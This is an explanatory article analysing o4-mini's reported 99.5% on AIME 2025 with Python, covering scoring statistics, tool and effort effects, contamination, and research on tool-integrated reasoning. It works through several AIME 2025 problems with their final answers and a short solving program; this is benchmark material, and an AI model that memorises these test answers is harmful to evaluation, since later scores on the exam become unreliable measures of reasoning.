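# o4-mini's 99.5% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter

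## What OpenAI measured and reported

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two AI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. It tested o4-mini on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American school students. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini answered 99.5% of the problems correctly on a single attempt when it could write and run Python programs as it worked, and 92.7% without Python.

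### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as one stage in the series of contests that selects the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Students first take the AMC 10 or the AMC 12, which are much larger contests, and the MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12. The best AIME scorers go on to the national olympiads, where they write full proofs over nine hours.

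The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and there is no partial credit. This makes the exam convenient for testing AI models, because a program can grade it by comparing numbers, and a blind guess has only one chance in a thousand of being right. But the grading ignores the reasoning, so a sound derivation and a lucky pattern earn the same point if they end in the same number. Researchers call questions graded this way final-answer problems, as opposed to proof problems, where the marker reads the whole argument. The questions are hard even for strong students. In 2025 the median entrant, already selected from the top few percent of a self-selected group, got 6 of the 15 right.

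A student listing, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*, gives the 2025 dates as 6 February for AIME I and 12 February for AIME II. AIME II, which the association is dropping from 2027, is for students who cannot make the main date, and nobody may sit both papers. That rule need not apply to AI models, so the "AIME 2025" benchmark combines the two papers, for a total of 30 problems.

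The MAA competition rules allow pens and pencils, blank scratch paper, rulers, compasses and erasers, and they ban calculators, phones and "similar electronic devices of any kind". A student who takes the exam digitally may use a laptop or tablet with a single tab open to the competition. According to the rules, no question requires a calculator. The problem setters therefore write for someone who has to find a short solution because the long one would take too much arithmetic.

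### The model and its tool

o4-mini was a reasoning model: before replying, it produced a long stretch of working in text, in which it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI described it as a smaller model built for fast and cheap reasoning, strongest in mathematics, coding and visual tasks, and released it as the successor to o3-mini.

In April 2025, o4-mini's new ability was to use tools in the middle of that working. OpenAI had trained both new models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This training included tool use, so the models learned both how and when to use a tool. The relevant tool here is a Python interpreter, which runs Python code. The model writes a few lines of code, the interpreter runs them, and the output goes back into the model's working. The model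 can then use the result or write more code, without being prompted at each step. On a given AIME problem, o4-mini might have called Python many times or not at all.

The score also depends on reasoning effort, a setting (low, medium or high) that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. More thinking generally produces better answers at a higher price. OpenAI ran its evaluations at the high setting, which it said was similar to the option ChatGPT listed separately as "o4-mini-high". Someone who chose plain o4-mini in ChatGPT was therefore using a slightly different system from the one OpenAI tested.

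### The scores and OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI reported two numbers for each model. Pass@1 is the share of problems answered correctly on one attempt, usually averaged over repeated runs. Consensus@8 is the share of problems for which the most common answer among eight attempts is correct.

| Model, with Python | Pass@1 | Consensus@8 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.5% | 100% |
| o3 | 98.4% | 100% |

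Consensus@8 is stricter than a score that counts a problem as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI used that looser kind of score for the hacking exercises in the same release, where a model had twelve tries at each. It requires someone who can recognise the successful try. Voting needs no answer key, so a user could ask the model the same question eight times, take the most common answer, and expect the accuracy that consensus@8 measures, at about eight times the cost.

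In the same paragraph as these scores, OpenAI warned that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty of the AIME exam" and that readers should not compare the results with those of models that had no tools. It offered the 99.5% as an example of how well o4-mini used the tools it had, which is a narrower claim than one about mathematical ability.

o4-mini's lead over the larger o3 also deserves little weight. The gap of 1.1 points comes to a third of a problem per 30, and it vanishes under voting. Both models were at the top of the scale, a condition known as saturation: leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI used the word itself that day about a different test. In the system card, the safety and evaluation document that OpenAI (2025) published alongside the models, it reported near-perfect scores on a set of its own coding interview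 questions and concluded that the evaluation seemed to be saturated.

### How 99.5% and 100% fit together

The reported 99.5% must be an average over several runs, because a single run through the 30 problems scores 100% with no mistakes and 96.7% with one. It corresponds to roughly three mistakes in every twenty runs.

If OpenAI ran all 30 problems the same number of times and rounded to one decimal place, it needed at least seven runs to get 99.5%, with one mistake in 210 attempts. Eight runs could not produce that score, since one mistake in 240 attempts rounds to 99.6% and two round to 99.2%. For o3's 98.4%, the minimum is fifteen runs. The actual numbers may well have been much larger.

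How can a model that sometimes fails score 100% by consensus? Voting removes mistakes that are occasional and keeps those that are habitual. Take the least favourable case for o4-mini, in which every one of its misses fell on the same problem. It would then miss that problem 15% of the time and solve it 85% of the time. Out of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least five are correct is

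P(at least 5 of 8) = Σ C(8,k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(8−k), for k = 5 to 8, which is about 0.979.

Even if all the misses fell on one problem, a strict majority would be right on it about 98% of the time, and the model would never miss the other 29. If the misses fell evenly on three problems, the model would solve each of them 95% of the time, and the vote would be right on all three about 99.9% of the time. A consensus score of 100% is therefore the expected result of a pass@1 of 99.5% and adds almost no information about o4-mini.

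The eight-attempt consensus score adds some information for o3. A pass@1 of 98.4% means o3 missed an average of 0.48 problems per run. If those misses had all been on one problem, o3 would have solved it only 52% of the time, and a strict majority of eight attempts would have been right 41% of the time.

| Where the misses fall | Success rate on each such problem | Chance that a strict majority of eight is right on all of them |
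|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one problem | 85% | 98% |
| o4-mini, three problems | 95% | 99.9% |
| o3, one problem | 52% | 41% |
| o3, three problems | 84% | 92% |

So either o3's mistakes were spread over several problems, or its wrong answers differed from one another. Differing wrong answers make voting more effective, because consensus picks the most common answer even if it falls short of a majority. If every wrong answer were a different number, two correct answers would be enough to win, and o3's chance on that hard problem would rise from 41% to 97%. The figures in the table are therefore the low end of what voting can achieve.

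None of this arithmetic accounts for the small size of the exam. Repeating the same 30 problems a hundred times gives a precise measure of how o4-mini does on those problems, but not of how it would do on new ones. In the system card, OpenAI described a similar limitation of the confidence intervals it calculated for other tests. Its method resamples a model's attempts at each problem, so it captures the variation between attempts but not all of the variation between problems. The intervals can also be too narrow when success rates are near 0% or 100% and attempts are few. OpenAI's text gives no interval for the AIME score. As a rough guide, if the 30 problems were a random sample of AIME-style problems and a model got every one right, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly one in ten on such problems in general.

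### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI attached notes to several of the other results in its announcement. For tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, it stated that the scores were averages over five runs. For SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, it gave the number of tasks, the number it had left out and the amount of text the model could handle at once, and it estimated how much that last setting had helped. The AIME result has no such note. The announcement does not give the number of runs or any limit on the tokens (word fragments) that o4-mini could use on a problem, and it includes no transcripts or any of the Python that o4-mini wrote.

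The system card does not supply the missing information, as its more than thirty pages never mention the AIME. The omission is unsurprising because the document is mainly about safety, and a school mathematics contest has little bearing on that. The card does show that OpenAI could describe its procedure when it chose to, since it explains that pass@1 on SWE-bench is an average over four tries per task.

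The most serious omission is the transcripts, which would show which problem or problems o4-mini got wrong and how often it used Python to find an answer rather than to check one it had already worked out. Those two uses of Python would produce the same score but call for very different interpretations of it.

It is also unclear what OpenAI did about contamination, the presence of test problems or close versions of them in a model's training data. The announcement came 69 days after AIME I and 63 days after AIME II, which left little time for the exact problems to enter the training data. They could still have done so, because MAA rules let students discuss the problems from the morning after the competition period ends, and OpenAI trained its models partly on public internet data. Older contest problems that resemble the 2025 ones would have been available for years.

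The system card also counts it as contamination when a model with web access looks up an answer. For tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked certain websites and had a second model check each attempt for copied answers. OpenAI mentions only a Python interpreter for the AIME, so browsing was presumably off, but it does not confirm this or say whether the interpreter could reach the internet.

Outsiders could have settled some of this by rerunning the test, but that has become hard to do. It was already awkward at launch, when developers could connect o4-mini to their own Python interpreter but could not yet use OpenAI's built-in one within the model's reasoning. OpenAI promised that for "soon". In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help page confirms that it did. Developers could still use the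 model through the API, the service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI deprecated o4-mini there too, meaning that it announced the model's retirement, and its *Deprecations* page set the shutdown for 23 October 2026. By November o4-mini was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. After a shutdown date a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, although OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team. The same list gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for o3.

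## Comparing the scores with and without Python

To measure what Python added to o4-mini's score, a tester has to run the model on the same problems at the same reasoning effort, with and without the interpreter. OpenAI has published such scores for several of its models, including o4-mini, o3, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

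OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the AIME 2025 scores for o4-mini and o3 without tools. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to do mathematics with code, gives o4-mini's score without tools on the 2024 exam. The table's other scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). All scores in this table are pass@1 at high effort.

| Model | Exam | Without tools | With tools | Misses per 30 problems | Share of misses removed |
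|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.19 → 0.15 | 93% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2024 | 93.4% | 98.7% | 1.98 → 0.39 | 80% |
| o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 3.33 → 0.48 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 97.9% | 2.25 → 0.63 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2024 | 95.8% | 96.6% | 1.26 → 1.02 | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 91.7% | 98.7% | 2.49 → 0.39 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 92.1% | 96.0% | 2.37 → 1.20 | 49% |

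Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near the top of the scale. With Python, o4-mini gained 6.8 points on AIME 2025, out of a possible 7.3. The change is clearer in the number of problems it missed, which fell from an average of 2.19 out of 30 without Python to 0.15 with it, a reduction of about 93%. That percentage depends on very few mistakes. If OpenAI made only seven runs with Python, the minimum that fits its score, o4-mini made one mistake in all of them, and a second would have lowered the reduction to 87%.

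Tools also changed the order of the models. o3 had the lowest score of the four on AIME 2025 without tools and gained the most from them, and the small gpt-oss model overtook the large one. The four scores with tools are within half a problem of each other, so the new order means little in itself. But tools also change the order on tests where scores are further below 100%. *MathConstraint* (2026) gave models 329 automatically generated combinatorics problems and found that access to Python changed both the scores and the ranking. Claude 4.6 Sonnet rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. A model's score with tools therefore can't be reliably estimated from its score without them, or the reverse.

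### Reasoning effort

Independent testing produced a similar score for o4-mini without Python. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, gave o4-mini four attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, without tools and with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. At high effort, o4-mini scored 91.7%, one point below OpenAI's result. o3 scored 89.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's 88.9%.

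MathArena also ran o4-mini at medium and low effort, where it scored 84.2% and 61.7%. Raising the effort from low to high therefore added 30 points, more than four times as much as Python did. Comparing o4-mini's 99.5% with its medium-effort score without tools would mix the two effects. The gap is 15.3 points, and Python would account for less than half of it.

The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, since Python could add at most 7.3 points at high effort. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models with and without tools at every effort setting, so their results show the effect of tools at lower scores.

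| AIME 2025 | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, without tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with tools | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without tools | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with tools | 57.5% | 90.4% | 98.7% |

At low effort, tools added more than 20 points to each model's score. Going from low to high effort without tools added 42 points for the larger model and 55 for the smaller, so effort had a larger effect than tools. Each can partly replace the other, since both models scored about the same at medium effort with tools as at high effort without them.

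As effort rises, tools add fewer points but remove a larger share of errors. For gpt-oss-120b, that share rose from 45% at low effort to 58% at medium and 72% at high. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3 further and reported the same pattern in *Nemotron-Math*. Python raised the model's score from 71.0% to 84.9% at medium effort, removing 48% of its errors, and from 84.0% to 94.9% at high effort, removing 68%. The 93% for o4-mini is for high effort, so the share would probably have been smaller at lower settings.

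### Comparisons that change more than the tool

A chart panel labelled "With Tools" in OpenAI's gpt-oss model card shows AIME 2025 scores for five models, including o3-mini at 86.5% and o4-mini at 99.5%. According to a footnote, however, OpenAI ran o3-mini without tools. The two scores differ by 13 points, but the gap is only 6.2 points when neither model uses tools, so more than half of the difference in the chart comes from the tool.

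Even when one team runs the same model with and without Python, the two setups can differ in less obvious ways. NVIDIA's *Inference with gpt-oss-120b using stateful Python code execution* (2025) reports that the model, run at high effort with 16 attempts per problem, scored 94.2% on AIME 2025 without Python and 96.7% with it. Python removed 43% of the errors in this test, compared with 72% in OpenAI's. But NVIDIA used a different interface for each setting and capped the length of answers only in the Python runs. In those runs, the model gave no answer in 0.83% of attempts, which accounted for a quarter of its remaining misses. Without Python, it always gave one. The cap may therefore have caused some of the errors that remained with Python.

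The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affects the score. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for disclosing neither the harness nor the exact tools behind its gpt-oss scores. Mavrin worked out which tools the smaller model expected, built a harness around them and got 91.7% on AIME 2025 at medium effort, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.5% to 95.0%. OpenAI's 90.4% falls inside that range. For the larger model with Python, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) reports 99.2%, compared with 97.9% from OpenAI and 96.7% from NVIDIA. This 2.5-point spread for one model is wider than the gap between o4-mini and o3 with Python, which is another reason not to rank models on such scores.

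Offering a model a tool can change its behaviour even when the model never uses the tool. Cheng and colleagues gave Python to two Qwen3 reasoning models on BeyondAIME, a harder set of contest-style problems. The larger model never called Python, yet its score fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The smaller one almost never called it and fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. After Cheng and colleagues trained the models to use the tool, the larger one reached 99.2% on AIME 2025. So the difference between a model's scores with and without Python measures the effect of offering Python to that particular model, including any effect on its reasoning in text. OpenAI had trained o4-mini to use tools, which makes a loss of this kind less likely, but the comparison still combines the effect of using Python with any effect on the model's reasoning in text.

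### Could the gap be chance?

A model's score varies a good deal from run to run. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recorded repeated runs on AIME 2025, and one Qwen3 model scored from 73.3% to 90.0%, with an average of 80.4%. The standard deviation for most of the models was about 4 to 7 points, so one run with Python and one without would be weak evidence for a gap of 6.8 points.

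OpenAI must have made at least five runs without Python to get 92.7%, which matches 11 misses in 150 attempts. The same arithmetic gave a minimum of seven runs for the 99.5%. Even with only these minimum numbers of runs, the gap between the scores would be about three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in an estimate. Luck between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap on these 30 problems.

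Whether the gap would carry over to new problems is harder to establish. MathArena estimates the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the share of correct answers and N the number of questions. For o4-mini without Python, the standard error is

√(0.927 × 0.073 / 30) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

The standard error is 1.3 points for the score with Python and 4.9 points for the difference between two separate samples. The observed gap is 1.4 standard errors of that difference, below the usual threshold of about two. If OpenAI had used one set of 30 problems with Python and another without, the gap might have arisen because the Python set was easier.

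MathArena reports a score of 91.7% plus or minus 4.9 points for o4-mini at high effort, an interval that looks more precise than this calculation allows. Its width matches N = 120, which treats the four answers to each of the 30 problems as answers to four different problems. Four attempts at one problem are weaker evidence of performance on new problems than single attempts at four different ones. With N = 30, the margin would be 9.9 points.

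OpenAI used the same problems in both settings, so a tester can compare the success rates on each problem rather than the two totals, which cancels out the difficulty of the exam. MathArena ranks models with a paired permutation test, and the same method would work here. The tester records how much Python raised or lowered the success rate on each of the 30 problems, then randomly flips the signs of those differences many times, adding them up each time. If Python made no real difference, totals as large as the observed one should turn up often.

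The outcome of a sign-flip test depends on how many problems Python helped with. With Python, o4-mini missed an average of 2.04 fewer problems per run, which requires an improvement on at least three problems. If Python improved the scores on exactly three problems and worsened none, randomly flipping the sign of each change would produce an equally lopsided total, in either direction, with probability 2/2³, or 25%. With six improved problems the probability is 2/2⁶, about 3%, and with eight it is below 1%. The published averages are compatible with all three cases, and OpenAI has not released the per-problem results that would distinguish them.

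Those results would also show whether Python made any problems harder. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that tools lowered leading models' accuracy by an average of 24% on the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems it classed as simple. A net gain can hide such losses, but o4-mini's must have been tiny, because it missed only 0.15 per 30 problems with Python, including any it also missed without it.

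OpenAI's figures for these four models allow at least 15 comparisons of scores with and without tools, across two exams and three effort levels, and the score with tools is higher in every one. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models are related and the problems recur, but they leave little doubt that tools raise scores. The size of the increase on a new exam is much less certain.

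### Contamination

The exam was public before o4-mini's release. MathArena also used an AI search tool and found older problems online that closely matched 8 of the exam's 30. It judged most of the 8 to be easier problems that did not affect the overall results.

Scores for individual problems support that judgement. *Control-R* (2025) reprints MathArena's results for several older models on AIME I, which had five of the eight problems with online matches. o3-mini at high effort missed an average of three problems on that exam, but only 0.5 of those were among the five. o1 at medium effort got all five right on every attempt. Both models lost most of their points on problems 13 to 15, for which MathArena found no match. o4-mini may have missed different problems, but these results suggest that its remaining errors were on problems without a known online version.

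Contamination would have raised o4-mini's score in both settings, because both used the same trained model. If the model remembered an answer, it could get that problem right without Python, leaving no error for Python to correct, so memorised answers tend to narrow the gap between the scores. If o4-mini solved all eight matched problems from memory in both settings, all its misses would be among the other 22. On those, it would have scored 90.0% without Python and 99.3% with it, a gap of 9.3 points instead of 6.8.

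The gpt-oss models fit this account. According to OpenAI, their knowledge ends in June 2024, after the 2024 exam but eight months before the 2025 one. At high effort, tools added 5.4 and 7.0 points to their scores on AIME 2025, so a large gain is possible without the exact problems in the training data. On AIME 2024 the gains were only 0.8 and 3.9 points. The 2024 results are also more suspect. MathArena found that most models did 10 to 20 points better on that exam than human results in the two years would predict, and Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark*, a public comparison of models, also called the stronger 2024 results suspicious. However, the 2024 problems may have been less suited to code, so the smaller gains do not prove that contamination narrowed the gap.

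Contamination could widen the gap only if it helped more when Python was available. This could have happened if the training data included a program that solves one of the problems, or if o4-mini had partly memorized an answer and used code to confirm it. OpenAI did not rule out that the interpreter had internet access, which could have distorted the comparison more by letting the model look up answers only when it had Python.

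## Judging a Python-assisted score against an exam taken by hand

OpenAI has not released o4-mini's results for individual problems, but the problems are public, so anyone can check how far a short program would get on each. The results would vary a great deal, even within a single exam.

### Three problems from AIME I

Problem 5 concerns the 40,320 eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once. Students had to count those divisible by 22 and give the difference between that count and 2025. The hand solutions that readers posted on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 5* all use the divisibility rule for 11: add up every other digit, add up the remaining digits, and the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. Since the eight digits total 36, the only possibility is that both sums equal 18. Eight sets of four digits add up to 18:

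{1,2,7,8}, {3,4,5,6}, {1,3,6,8}, {2,4,5,7}, {1,4,5,8}, {2,3,6,7}, {2,3,5,8}, {1,4,6,7}

One of these sets must fill the four positions that include the last digit. The number must end in an even digit, and every set contains exactly two even digits, so there are 2 choices for the last digit, 3! orders for the rest of the set and 4! orders for the other four digits. The count is 8 × 2 × 3! × 4! = 2,304, and the answer is 279.

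A model working in text can make mistakes when it lists the sets. In February 2025 o3-mini, at high effort, solved the problem in three attempts out of four. In the other attempt it listed {1,3,5,8}, {1,3,6,7} and {1,4,5,7}, each of which adds up to 17. A program can generate all 40,320 numbers and divide each by 22 in a fraction of a second, without using the list or the rule for 11.

Problem 15 asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers (a, b, c), each from 1 to 3⁶ = 729, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. The answer is the last three digits of that count. The first solution by hand on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15* uses the remainders that cubes leave on division by 2,187. The cubes of the 81 multiples of 9 leave only three different remainders, 27 times each. The cubes of the other 162 multiples of 3 leave 18 remainders, nine times each, and the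 remaining 486 cubes all leave different ones. Four kinds of triple meet the condition, and they contribute 3, 6, 2 and 4 times 3¹⁰. The total is 15 × 3¹⁰ = 885,735, so the answer is 735.

Both o1 and o3-mini failed this problem on every attempt in February 2025. They tried to prove that a, b and c must all be multiples of 9, which is false, since (1, 3, 314) works. With Python, five lines are enough:

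```python
from collections import Counter
M = 3**7
r = Counter(a**3 % M for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1))
N = sum(r[x] * r[y] * r[(-x - y) % M] for x in list(r) for y in list(r))
print(N, N % 1000)
```

The program counts how many of the 729 cubes leave each remainder when divided by 2,187. For each pair of remainders, it then looks up how many cubes would bring the sum to a multiple of 2,187. There are 507 different remainders, so there are about 257,000 pairs. Checking all 387 million triples directly would give the same answer, but a plain Python loop could take a minute or more.

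Problem 15 may explain much of what o4-mini gained from Python. When the research group Epoch AI published *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, its review of the model xAI released in July 2025, no model in the available test data had ever solved the problem. Those data included MathArena's results, where o4-mini at high effort gave 10 wrong answers in 120 attempts without tools, four at each problem. Four of the 10 wrong answers must therefore have been on Problem 15. With Python, o4-mini missed only 0.15 problems per run in total, so it must have solved Problem 15 at least 85% of the time. If it failed the problem in all of OpenAI's runs without tools, Problem 15 accounts for more than 40% of its total gain of 2.04 problems per run.

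Problem 14 is less suited to code. It gives the side lengths and two of the angles of a pentagon ABCDE and asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners. The total has the form m + n√p, and the answer is m + n + p. A program can place the pentagon on a coordinate grid and search for the best point, but the search returns a decimal, 70.908965…, and the answer requires the whole numbers m, n and p. One way to find them is to subtract each possible m, from 1 to 70, and square the result, which equals the whole number n²p when m is correct. Only m = 38 gives a whole number, 1,083, which is 19² × 3. The total is therefore 38 + 19√3, and the answer is 60.

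Matching a decimal to an expression gives good evidence for the answer but doesn't prove it, because the two can agree to many places without being equal. The method is safe here only because the form of the answer is given in the question. The solutions on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 14* derive the exact value and show that the best point is the Fermat point of triangle ACD, which has the smallest total distance to that triangle's corners, and that it lies on the line from B to E. The exam gives the same credit for either method.

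The AIME would also give full credit for a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning. One of the solutions to Problem 15 on Art of Problem Solving started as a ChatGPT argument that gave 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples. Another user found with a simple program that this count was too small by a factor of 5, so the poster multiplied by 5 at the end without justification. The last three digits of the result, 735, are the correct answer.

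### The case against allowing Python

Epoch AI argued that people should disregard AIME scores obtained with Python. xAI had published higher scores for Grok 4 with Python on the AIME and on HMMT, another final-answer contest for high school students. Epoch considered this the wrong way to run either contest because the setters wrote the problems to be solved by hand and never meant them to stay hard for someone who could program. It gave Problem 15 as an example. xAI paid for Epoch's review, but that is little reason to distrust the criticism, since Epoch kept editorial control and was criticizing xAI's own charts.

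The objection to Python is strongest when o4-mini is compared with people, because human entrants had no computer or calculator. The top 1% of them scored 84.4% on AIME 2025, according to MathArena, or about 12.7 questions out of 15. o4-mini's 99.5% is 15.1 points higher, but 6.8 of those points came from using Python. Its 92.7% without tools is the better figure for this comparison. That score still beats the top 1%, so the claim that o4-mini outscored nearly every student doesn't depend on Python.

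A fair human comparison for the 99.5% would be the score of strong students who could program and use a computer during the exam. MathArena doesn't report such a score, because its human contestants took the exam under the normal rules. The score would probably be well above 84.4%, since any student who can write a loop could solve Problem 5 and many could also solve Problem 15.

### Why a score with Python still counts for something

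A model can still do poorly on the AIME with Python. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python, and it scored 29.2% on AIME 2025. They then examined 960 of its responses to the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and found that 615 were wrong. In 36% of the wrong responses, all the code had run without an error, but the model had written the wrong program or misused the result. Choosing the right program therefore takes mathematical understanding, although usually less than solving the problem by hand.

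How much understanding is needed to solve a problem with code depends on the subject. On problems from AIME 2024 and a harder collection, OlymMATH, Bai and colleagues found that code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but barely in geometry. The difficulty in geometry tends to be setting up the figure correctly, and even an accurate calculation is useless if the figure is wrong. A high score with Python on an exam that includes geometry therefore partly reflects reasoning in text.

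Another reply is that people use these models with tools. OpenAI trained o4-mini to call Python, and someone who wants a correct answer has no reason to turn Python off. A score with tools is therefore more relevant than one without for predicting how well o4-mini would have served that person. This is a good reason to publish scores with tools, but a weak reason to use the AIME to get them, because fewer of its problems are hard when computers are allowed.

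Nor does taking Python away recreate the exam that students sit. Students get one try and about 12 minutes per question, while MathArena averaged four answers of up to 64,000 tokens each. That much room suits a different style of mathematics. Problem 9 of AIME I rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the fourth quadrant. A strong student may notice that for this curve the rotation has the same effect as reflection in a line, so the point is simply where that line meets the parabola. Epoch AI found that language models instead write out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute, and solve

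3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

They did this reliably without any tools. Epoch says that models "grind out" their solutions, and that Grok 4 improved on earlier models by doing longer calculations with fewer mistakes.

Text-only scores are not perfectly comparable with human scores, but they are much more comparable than scores with Python. A patient student with an extra hour could solve the quartic equation, while checking the 40,320 numbers in Problem 5 by hand, at ten seconds each, would take 112 hours.

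### Python and the range of problems a model can solve

If Python were only a fast calculator, it should help on problems that reduce to calculation and make little difference elsewhere. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train two versions, one with Python and one with text only. They tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 512 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The 512 problems were the hardest that a program could grade reliably.

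Lin and Xu sampled 256 attempts per problem and reported pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score, while pass@256 roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve at all.

| Test | Measure | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
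| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | pass@1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | pass@256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On AIME 2025, the model left four of the 30 problems unsolved after 256 text-only attempts, but only one when it could use Python. Of the 512 problems in the Omni-MATH set, it solved about 79 (15.4%) only with Python and about nine (1.8%) only without it.

Some of the improvement may come from training rather than Python. Although Lin and Xu trained a text-only version, they label the text model in these comparisons "Qwen3 8B", which suggests the original model without the extra training. This possibility matters most for pass@1, which reinforcement learning usually raises. It matters less at 256 attempts, because earlier research found that models trained this way in text often solve fewer problems than the original when both get many tries.

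Lin and Xu explain the gain by the cost of writing things down. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and it would take no more for a billion. In text, the cost grows with every number checked. Lin and Xu turn this into a theorem. If supp_B(M) is the set of strategies that model M can carry out within B tokens, then for large enough problems

supp_B(text only) ⊂ supp_B(with Python),

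where the set on the left is strictly smaller. Everything the text model can do is still possible with Python, because the model can ignore the tool, and some long computations fit the limit only as code. Problem 5 is a small example. At ten tokens per number, checking all 40,320 in text would take about 403,000 tokens, more than six times MathArena's limit.

The theorem applies less directly to the AIME than this example suggests. It concerns problems that can grow without limit, while AIME setters make sure every problem has a short solution. It also describes what a model could do, and in practice a model may still use Python badly even if it could ignore it. Cheng and colleagues saw scores fall when they offered Python to models that had not learned to use it, and the same cause may explain some of the nine lost Omni-MATH problems.

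To test whether calculation explained the whole gain, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suited an algorithm, from 1 for purely abstract problems to 5 for those a textbook algorithm would solve directly. Python helped most on the highly rated problems, but on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts.

In the transcripts, the model often reasoned first and computed afterwards. One problem asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another fits in a circle of a certain radius. The model turned the geometry into the equation

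m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

and wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs for a solution. No algorithm could have started from the polygon, so the first step was real mathematics. The second step was looser. The program only checked whether the difference between the two sides changed sign between fixed endpoints, which can miss solutions, and the model accepted its count of 940 without showing that it had missed none.

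So Python does more than arithmetic, at least for this model. But the 9-point figure is rough, because it depends on another model's ratings and on answer-only grading over 256 attempts. That grading also gives credit for guesses improved by a numerical experiment.

### o4-mini on problems that code alone cannot solve

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about o4-mini. It tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems. These came from a set of 1,679 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had picked out of several collections as problems on which Python helps but does not suffice.

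o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4% with Python. Its gain of 19.3 points was the largest of the seven, and the average was 5.5. If GPT-5 chose the problems well, brute-force search alone can't explain this result, which supports the view that o4-mini was good at combining code with reasoning. Python removed about 35% of its misses here, compared with 93% on AIME 2025. The settings may have differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if many AIME problems give way to code more easily.

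Fatahi Bayat and colleagues included only 13 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in their set, compared with more than half of the Omni-MATH problems they considered. GPT-5 classified the other 47 as problems where Python either would not help or would be enough by itself. The AIME therefore has few problems of the kind that best tests reasoning and code together. The published count combines the two excluded groups, so it does not show how many of the 60 a program alone could solve.

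Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also asked whether Python made the reasoning worse even when the final answer was right. Their measures for o4-mini point in different directions:

| Measure, on correctly answered problems | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the reference solution that o4-mini left out | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| Score from a model trained to check individual steps | 73.6% | 67.9% |
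| Head-to-head comparisons won | 49.0% | 50.9% |

The first two measures are worse with Python and the third is slightly better. The head-to-head comparison favoured the solutions without Python for five of the seven models, all except o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the general pattern "tool-induced myopia", meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to whatever the tool can compute. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive whole numbers with a certain property. It searched up to a limit, found three sets, and concluded that the output "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

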